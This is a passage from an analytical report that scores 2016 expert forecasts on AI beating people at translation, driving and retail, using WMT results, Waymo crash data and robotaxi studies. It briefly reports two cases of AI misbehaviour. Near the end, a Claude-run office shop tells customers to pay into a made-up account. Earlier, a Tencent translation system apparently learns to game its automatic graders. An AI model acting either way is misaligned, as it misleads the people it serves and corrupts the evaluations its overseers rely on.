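Individual judgments this noisy can still give a reliable average over hundreds of passages, but they are a reason to distrust a verdict based on a few readers or a gap of a point or two.

### What WMT has found since

By 2024, the year of the forecast, machines were beating professional translators in some language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed the human translation in the top group for 7 of 11 pairs. In the other four, at least one system did significantly better.

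The 2025 round is the most detailed, and it follows most of the 2020 recommendations. All the source texts were originals, and annotators judged passages of about 100 words while able to see the surrounding document. Most annotators were professional translators or linguists, though paid bilingual crowdworkers rated six of the languages. The organizers also picked harder texts than before for news, social media and speech, and had people grade the half of the test on which the systems differed most.

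*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 language pairs that had a professional human translation. The table compares the human translation's average score with the best system's. The last two rows use MQM, where scores closer to zero are better.

| Language pair | Professional | Best system | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
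| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | AI |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | AI |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | AI |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | AI |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | AI |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | AI |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | AI |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | AI |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | AI |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Professional |
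| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | Tie |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professional |

AI did better than professional translators in nine language pairs, worse in five, and tied in one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall. These systems date from mid-2025, and the labs have replaced them several times since.

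Some of the wins are weak evidence that AI translates better than people. The annotators found every translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, close to worthless, including the professional one, and many systems produced Swahili instead. Gemini beat the professional translation with a score of only 9.8 out of 100. AI's 13-point lead in English to Russian translation may partly reflect a weak human translation, since two automatic judges also gave that translation the lowest marks of the 13 they graded.

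WMT gets its human translations from various agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues note that these don't get the checking that a sworn translation or a published novel would. Tom Kocmi, one of WMT's organizers, told the translation industry publication Slator that the translators face fatigue and time pressure, and he called claims of human parity unreliable. So "better than a professional" at WMT means better than a professional doing an ordinary commercial job, which may be how most professional translation gets done.

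The annotators made mistakes too. A researcher with translation experience checked the Serbian results and found that the annotators had missed some nonexistent words and marked some correct passages as errors. They also seemed to have marked down some passages just for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and did so inconsistently, giving these passages anything from 10 to 90 points. The researcher regraded nine of the translations on 40 documents and also marked passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. But Gemini still had a higher score and fewer errors, so its lead held up when the translations were re-examined, unlike Microsoft's.

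### Have machines pulled ahead since?

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, argue that human translations are no longer the best available. They examined the WMT rounds where professionals marked errors with MQM. A human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Across the human translations, the share of passages with at least one error ranged from 19% to 87%. The English-to-Spanish translation had the lowest share but still finished eighth out of 15, so sloppy human work does not explain all of the losses.

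However, their data stops at 2024. WMT graded two language pairs with MQM in 2025, and the human translation scored best in both, although its lead in Korean was not significant. From Japanese to Chinese, the human translation ranked second in 2024 and first outright in 2025. The texts were harder in 2025 and other things changed too, so two rounds can't show which way the trend is going.

The 2026 round is a poorer test of machines against people. The WMT (2026) organizers encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it (post-editing), and planned to have no human translation at all for many language pairs. A corrected machine translation can't show how well a person translates alone. These choices do make sense for an event meant to rank AI systems.

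Rankings by an AI judge can suggest whether people still add anything to machine translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that graded that round's entries. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, better than any AI system, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Perhaps a professional working from a good draft beats both the machine and a professional working alone. Or perhaps the AI judge gives better ranks to text that stays close to the structure of the original, as machine output does and free human translation doesn't. Only human ratings can distinguish between these explanations.

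Automatic scores can be misleading. In 2025 a Tencent system called Shy-hunyuan-MT got the highest automatic scores in all but one of the language pairs, but human annotators ranked it well below the best systems. Its developers had used two automatic graders in training, so it may have learned to produce translations that such graders score highly.

Automatic scores are still the main evidence on the newest models. On Tencent's own grading scale, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 95 out of 100 for translating between English and about 30 other languages. On another 64 languages with less training data, it scores 94, compared with 79 for the commercial service Microsoft Translator. The test set has been public since 2022, so models may have seen it in training, and there is no human score for comparison. Even so, less common languages seem to be much less of a weakness than they were.

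Real documents are still harder to translate than test sets. When Tencent checked its previous translation model on 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of the outputs had at least one accuracy problem. The new model reduced the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. Scoring the survey's item requires knowing how often a bilingual amateur would make mistakes on the same texts, which is unknown.

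### Which texts, and which languages?

The survey item uses "most" twice, which leaves a scorer with a lot to decide. In the 2025 results, AI at least tied with the professional in eight of the 12 pairs with English as the source language (67%). That is "most" if the word means more than half, but not if it means nearly all. If the scorer weights each language by its number of native speakers, the result depends almost entirely on Chinese, which has more native speakers than the other 11 languages combined. AI then passes easily, and its loss in Icelandic barely affects the result. If "popular" means the three languages that the item names, AI wins in Chinese and Czech and narrowly loses in Arabic.

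Even the Arabic result depends on the choice of dialect. WMT asked for Egyptian Arabic, which people in Egypt speak every day. Many systems instead produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world for news and official documents, and some of them scored below 5 out of 100. The survey specified only "Arabic". Modern Standard Arabic would be the natural choice for most written documents, and a test of it might have produced quite different results.

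Direction matters too, because a system may be better at translating into English than out of it. A list of $n$ languages has $n(n-1)$ directions, so the 33 languages in Tencent's main test give 1,056. A scorer could use the directions in an existing test set such as WMT24++, but *North Small Translate* (2026) describes it as covering only translation from English, into 55 languages and dialects.

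A forecast about "most types of text" also needs a list of those types. The English texts at WMT in 2025 were news, social media posts, speech and fiction. Translation into the same language can look solved or unsolved depending on the type. For Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. Part of the low speech score comes from speech recognition errors, because the systems worked from flawed automatic transcripts or from the original video. It is also debatable whether speech counts as a type of text.

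The high score on fiction is also less impressive than it sounds. The English sample was two chapters of a story by an amateur writer, and the organizers did not select it for difficulty. Annotators looking for errors may give full marks to a translation that is correct but dull, because they have no way to record the loss of the author's voice.

WMT did not test contracts, patents or medical records that year, though people regularly pay translators for this work. In medicine, *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compares human and AI translations of 100 documents into Tetun, a language of East Timor. Raters scored both highly but rated the human versions significantly higher for medical accuracy and fluency. Tetun is not a popular language by any definition, so this result doesn't contradict the survey's item, but it is evidence against any broader claim that AI translates better than people. For commercial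 work between English and Chinese, tcworld's *Human expertise vs. AI for English-Chinese localization* reports on a 2026 benchmark in which no single way of working was best for every type of content. Human input gave stronger results where factual accuracy mattered most.

A scorer could weight each type of text by how many words of it people translate, which would favor web pages and chat messages, or by how much they spend translating it, which would favor legal and technical documents. Both methods are reasonable, and they could easily lead to different conclusions about whether AI translates better than people.

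### Translators' jobs

Translators' employment is much better evidence about demand than about quality, though people often cite it to settle the matter one way or the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared nearly 700 local US labor markets between 2010 and 2023. Where use of Google Translate rose by one percentage point more, employment of translators grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimate that the country would otherwise have gained some 28,000 more translation jobs.

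Most of that period came before chatbots, and in many of those years machine translation was clearly worse than a professional's. Customers used it anyway because it was free, immediate and good enough for a hotel review. A machine can therefore take work from translators without matching them. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI. Those losses reflect decisions by clients, who may have cared more about price than quality.

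The continued employment of translators is just as ambiguous as evidence. The organization Levermore knew of in 2023, which still paid bilingual students to translate, may have found them better than AI, or it may not have tried the latest systems. Some clients also need a person to take legal responsibility for a translation, however good the machine is. As post-editing spreads, many people who still work as translators will be correcting AI output, so the number of translators will become a less reliable measure of how much translation people do themselves.

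### Which readings has AI met?

AI can very probably translate ordinary written text in most widely spoken languages as well as a bilingual person who is unskilled at translation, which is what the survey asked about. The evidence is indirect, because WMT doesn't test amateurs. But the best systems were beating paid professionals in several language pairs by 2024, and in most of those tested by 2025. An amateur would have to be better than those professionals to beat the systems. Even where professionals won in 2025, the gap was often small, at 3.4 points in Japanese and 1.5 in Egyptian Arabic, and an unskilled translator could easily score that much lower than a professional. The forecast of even odds by 2024 looks good on this reading. A scorer who takes "most" to mean nearly all, or who counts speech and dialects, could still reasonably wait for a direct test against amateurs.

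The abstract's version, that AI will be better than humans, can't be scored until someone says which humans. If it means bilingual people with no training in translation, AI has probably met the forecast too, at least for written text in Chinese, Czech, Russian and the other major languages where it beat professionals. If it means that no human translates better, the 2025 results for Japanese and Icelandic count against it, though newer models may have closed those gaps.

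Whether AI is **as good as an expert or professional** remains disputed. In 2025, AI matched or beat agency translations in 10 of 15 language pairs, though one of them was Maasai, where both translations were unusable. If the standard is an ordinary commercial translation of a news article into Czech, it is fair to say that AI has passed the professionals. No similar test has compared current models with a skilled translator who has enough time and an editor, working on a contract or a serious novel. The respondents never forecast that AI would reach that higher standard in 2024.

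## Has AI become better than people at driving?

People who say that AI now drives better than humans may mean that its cars crash less per mile on the streets where they operate, that it can drive anywhere a person can, or that it could do a professional driver's whole job. A system can have an excellent crash record and still be confined to a few cities, so a scorer has to know which meaning the forecaster intended.

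Respondents to the 2016 survey collectively gave even odds that by 2027 AI could do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply than people. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues shortened this to "driving a truck (by 2027)", which sounds like a much smaller achievement. Respondents who had studied in different regions agreed more about truck driving than about shop work. Their median answer for trucks was about 10 years for Asia, 11 for North America and 13 for Europe.

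### What "self-driving" covers

Engineers usually describe automated driving with a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, explains the upper levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

- At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Ford's BlueCruise is an example.
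- At Level 3, the car drives itself in stated conditions, but a person must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the car signals.
- At Level 4, the car does all the driving in stated conditions and needs no human supervision.
- At Level 5, the car can drive in all conditions. No such vehicle exists yet.

The stated conditions make up the car's operating area, which engineers call its operational design domain. Besides setting a boundary on a map, a company may limit its cars to certain kinds of road or weather.

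No Level 5 vehicle exists, so AI cannot drive everywhere a person can, and the limits are large. Waymo, the Google offshoot that runs the biggest American robotaxi service, publishes crash comparisons for five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the end of 2025 the company offered freeway trips around San Francisco only on certain stretches and only to customers who had signed up for them. It planned to enter five more cities in 2026, all in Texas and Florida. An ordinary driver from Minnesota can drive in all of these places and also in the snow at home.

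### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes its mileage and crash counts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes in which someone was hurt. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

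The last figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Chance could produce a count of three when the true average is anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their first comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most, by 96% (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common with Waymo. The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while the mileage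 has grown nearly fortyfold.

The table gives Waymo's June 2026 figures for the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
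| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another, and in most of these the Waymo is probably in front, where even a careful driver has only limited control over what the car behind does. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by IIHS, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

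Teoh and colleagues used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't tell the police even about crashes that hurt someone. So the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". At least two of the three authors had to agree. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes, including any they marked "maybe".

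Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on two crashes.

Insurance claims allow another comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All four reductions were statistically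 significant.

### Which human drivers?

These percentages depend on the human baseline as much as on Waymo's own crash rate. To calculate the baseline, the company starts with police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then makes two adjustments that can each raise the estimated human crash rate.

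One adjustment is for unreported injury crashes. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash figure to include them. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

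The other adjustment is for location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, where robotaxis spend a lot of time, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how many miles its own cars drive there. This is reasonable, but it makes a very large difference in San Francisco, as a comparison with IIHS's rates shows. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's estimate | Human drivers, IIHS |
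|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

Waymo's estimate of the crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the one from IIHS. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including quiet suburbs, and did not weight it by where Waymo drives.

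Comparing Waymo's own injury rate with the lower IIHS figures is unfair to the company, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. The figures also cover different years. Even so, Waymo's rate is 47% lower in San Francisco and between 50% and 63% lower in the other three cities. The choice of baseline therefore changes the headline figure of 82%, but not the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes.

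The choice of human baseline can change a result a lot, as the figures for cyclists show. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% higher. The Teoh figure comes from three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% lower than the human rate to well over three times as high. But Teoh and colleagues also used a human rate of 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles, while Waymo's table implies about 0.24. Cyclists are much more common in central San Francisco than in most of the Phoenix suburbs.

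Some comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers go wrong because they confuse crashes with vehicles in crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Nationally, there were 3.3 such vehicles per million miles in 2022, but only 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

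Critics also object that the average human crash rate is too easy to beat because it includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower rate than this does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The data can show whether a city has fewer crashes when a Waymo replaces a typical car, but not whether Waymo drives better than a good driver who is sober and attentive.

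Waymo's cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with no one on board. Of those, 81% caused no known injury, compared with 55% of crashes with passengers. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That is a strong answer, but it depends on the airbag figures having no similar bias.

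Waymo does not say who was at fault in its crashes because it considers fault a legal question. The insurance study provides partial evidence about fault, because it counts claims that other people make against the car's insurer. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five.

All of this evidence is about one company, Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage. Its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the IIHS count, nearly all of them in 2023, but the number of miles is missing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. That method can show that a smaller share of a company's crashes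 happen at intersections, but not that the company has fewer crashes.

A good average also doesn't rule out a serious design fault. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's statistics count this as one injury crash among nearly two hundred. Investigators want to know why it happened and whether it could happen again, and what they learn from a single crash can matter a great deal. Uber's program never recovered after its test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

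### Has Waymo driven far enough to say anything about deaths?

Deaths are so rare that a fleet needs an enormous mileage before their absence means much. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organization, calculated how much. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as that. If $r$ is the death rate per mile, the chance that the fleet would drive $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

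$$e^{-rn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{r}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

In 2016 no developer of self-driving cars had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed over 12 years to drive the required distance. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, said that proving safety might take hundreds of years.

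Waymo reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026, just short of the target. It had driven about 100 million of those miles since the start of the year, and earlier in 2026 it reported driving more than 4 million a week. If it kept up that pace, it passed 275 million in early July and 350 million by the start of December.

The target of 275 million miles applies only if nobody has died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any Level 4 vehicle in the reports they studied, which end in 2024. Waymo's later figures combine deaths and serious injuries in one category, which held about three crashes by June 2026. So at most about three crashes were fatal, unless Waymo failed to get the police report for a fatal crash.

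Each fatal crash raises the mileage needed. The 3.00 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one death, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. These values are upper limits from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events.

The rate of 1.09 is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. The IIHS data are a closer match. On surface streets in the areas where Waymo operated, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows the distance needed under each rate.

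| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed at the national rate (1.09) | Miles needed at the local rate (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 351 million |

In June 2026, Waymo could have passed the test against the local rate with one fatal crash but not two. Against the national rate, it would have narrowly failed even with no fatal crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and that it will publish one when it has.

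RAND estimated that a fleet only 20% safer than people would have to drive 5 billion miles to prove it. A fleet with a much lower death rate than people could prove it was safer in far fewer miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates like RAND's for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a test designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

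The calculation's main weakness is that it treats every mile as a draw from the same process. Waymo has changed its software and vehicles many times, and it keeps entering new areas. A clean record on Phoenix streets in 2023 is weak evidence of how a new version will drive on a Dallas freeway. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, called the paper "dated" in an exchange with Peter Ladkin, and said that later work had explored the limits of this kind of calculation. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that the paper ignored aerospace researchers who had addressed the same problem almost 25 years earlier.

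### Should help from a distance count against the car?

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he scores every New Year's Day. He predicted that before 2032, no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off. By January 2025, he was using a Waymo service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like" the one he had described.

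In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a category called "hemming and hawing" rather than simply marking the prediction wrong. He had added it a year earlier for cases where something seems to have happened but the underlying achievement is not what people expected, mostly because companies have undisclosed human help. Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. In 2018 it meant a car, perhaps a family's own, that would go wherever its owner told it to with no other human control. Now it means a taxi service with no driver in the car, and people in an operations center can help when a car gets stuck.

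The change from private cars to taxis shouldn't affect the score on this prediction, because Brooks's 2018 wording was about taxis and allowed a restricted area. He didn't say whether remote help was allowed. His argument about pick-up points is stronger, since the app chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house.

Waymo says that it uses remote assistance. When a car meets something unusual, it can ask a person for information about the scene. Waymo says that the car still does the driving, and that an outside audit found its program in line with industry best practice. But the company doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help. Brooks reports, without giving a source, a belief that they do so every few miles. Federal crash data don't help, because they don't distinguish between a person who steers a car remotely and one who only advises it.

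A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars can depend on human help. By nightfall, traffic lights were out across large areas of the city, and stationary Waymos were blocking busy intersections. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Three days later, Waymo said that its cars can do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but that a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" first. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended the service and had the cars pull over. It has since said it will give them information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively".

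Brooks concludes that the cars were relying on people to tell them how to behave. This may go too far, because Waymo's statement suggests that many of the 7,000 crossings needed no help, although it doesn't give the number of requests. But an average would hide this kind of failure, since help that a car rarely needs can still be essential if hundreds of cars need it in the same hour. Human drivers faced the same dark signals and didn't have to wait for someone in an operations center.

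How much remote help should count depends on the claim. For a claim about safety, it matters little as long as the company can keep staffing levels in step with the fleet. Waymo's crash rate covers the cars and their remote helpers together, and a pedestrian has little reason to care which of them prevented a collision. For the claim that AI does the driving, it depends on what the helper does. A person who steers the car from a desk is driving it, while one who confirms that a traffic light is out is doing something closer to what a helpful passenger does, at least if this happens rarely.

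Remote help matters most for claims about cost, because a company that needs one helper for every two cars saves far less than one that needs a helper for every hundred. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money. He also points to work that taxi drivers do unnoticed. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to fix minor problems, such as a door that a passenger left open, and it needs other people to clean the cars and plug them in.

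Crash statistics also leave out some poor driving that causes no harm. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a FedEx truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, on the steep street outside his house. He stood in the car's way each time, and it eventually turned around, he thinks because a remote worker told it to. He believes any human driver would have understood the situation and turned back. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in any of the safety studies.

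### Trucks and the 2027 date

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage than robotaxis. Aurora, an American developer, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though only to observe. A highway route between two terminals in Texas is a sensible place to start because it has few pedestrians and little snow, but it covers only a tiny part of what truck drivers do.

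Robotaxi results can't substitute for data on driverless trucks. Waymo's published comparisons exclude freeways, where long-distance trucks spend most of their time. None of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 miles an hour. A loaded truck also takes much longer to stop than a car and does more damage when it hits something. To show that driverless trucks crash less than human truckers, a company would have to publish its mileage, as Waymo does, and drive enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

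The forecast's deadline is the end of 2027, about a year away, and whether it comes true depends on which of the three claims is judged. If "driving a truck" means driving on a suitable highway with nobody in the cab, AI did that in 2025, two years early. If it means doing so with fewer crashes than people, AI may succeed by the deadline, but the public evidence is from taxis. If it means driving on any road and in any weather that a human trucker would accept, AI has not done it and is unlikely to in time.

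The survey item required more than that. A truck driver may also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, back into a cramped loading dock, fit snow chains, deal with paperwork and wait for help after a breakdown. One or more machines would have to do all of this without human help and at a lower cost. On that reading, this will very probably not happen by the forecast date, though a 50% forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily a bad one.

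Robots that load cargo and fit chains may already be feasible in the survey's sense. But it is not clear that the cost condition has been met, even for taxis, when a fleet has to send someone out to close a door.

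## Has AI become better than people at retail work?

Retail is the vaguest of the three cases. The translation item named a human standard and a range of texts, and anyone can count a driverless car's crashes. For retail, respondents in 2016 saw only the job title "retail salesperson" and the general rule that machines must do a job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave even odds of this happening by 2031, which is about five years away. The paper's abstract shortened the item to "working in retail", which would also include buyers, store managers and warehouse staff.

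### What did respondents picture?

Forecasts from respondents who had studied in different regions differed proportionally more for retail than for the other three jobs in the survey. The table gives the median number of years from 2016 that Grace and colleagues report for each region.

| Job | Asia | North America | Europe | Asia ÷ North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 0.96 |
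| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 80.0 | 0.88 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 0.77 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 0.50 |

Respondents from Asia were more optimistic about AI in general. They expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while North Americans expected this to take 74. But optimism can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups' forecasts for truck drivers were almost the same.

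Perhaps people pictured different shops. A machine could match the staff of a convenience store much more easily than the staff of a furniture showroom. Differences in wages probably don't explain the gap. Shop workers in most of Asia earn less than Americans do, so a machine there would have to be cheaper to compete, which should push the date later.

The gap between the regional medians is a reason to suspect that respondents understood the job title differently, but it doesn't prove they did, because nobody asked them what they had in mind. Also, many of those who studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere, only part of the sample got the job questions, and the regional medians come without margins of error.

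In reporting the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues raise two more doubts of this kind. Some people may have answered the job questions as if they were about adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. People may also think of physical work when they read about an occupation but not when they read about a task. Either tendency would matter a lot for retail, where much of the work is physical.

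### The job, task by task

The American occupational database O*NET OnLine lists 24 tasks for retail salespersons, an occupation that includes people who sell cars, furniture, appliances and clothes. Some tasks mostly involve talking, such as finding out what customers want and explaining how to look after a product. At least seven require physical work, including arranging displays, bagging purchases, cleaning shelves and helping people try things on.

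AI is probably strongest at advising customers. Amazon said in October 2025 that customers who used Rufus, its shopping chatbot, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who ask detailed questions about a blender are probably already closer to buying one, so the figure doesn't show that Rufus is good at selling. To find out whether it sells better than a person does, Amazon would have to assign shoppers at random to one or the other.

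**Finding goods and stocking shelves** are harder, at least in a physical shop. A website can recommend a product and find it in nearly the same step, but in a shop somebody may have to walk to the stockroom. Robots from the Tokyo company Telexistence restock drinks in several hundred Japanese convenience stores. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila monitor the robots and take control about 4% of the time, such as when one drops a can. The robots' task, putting bottles into a refrigerated rack from behind, is also one of the easiest kinds of stocking, because the shapes are regular and no customers are in the way.

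The best-known attempt to automate **taking payment** is Amazon's Just Walk Out. Cameras and shelf sensors record what each customer picks up, and the system charges them after they leave. In 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed review by a team of roughly 1,000 people in India. Amazon disputed this, saying the workers mainly labeled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits.

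Amazon may be right, but it never published the system's error rate alongside a human cashier's. It took the system out of its large American supermarkets in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced it would close its remaining Go and Fresh shops. It still sells the technology to other businesses, such as stadiums. The closures reflect the economics of running those shops at least as much as how well the cameras work, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do.

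Just Walk Out also changes the job, because no machine in the shop does what a cashier does. Ordinary self-checkout changes it further by giving most of the cashier's work to the customer, and it needs hardly any AI.

Handling returns and watching for thieves both require judging whether a customer is telling the truth. The most detailed evidence on how well AI does this comes from shops where an AI is in charge.

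### Shops that an AI runs

The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout. In early 2025, a version of Anthropic's model Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

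The AI made some errors that few human shopkeepers would make. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI to run an office vending business.

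The second phase went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, made sure the AI could always see what it had paid for each item, and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses mostly stopped, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

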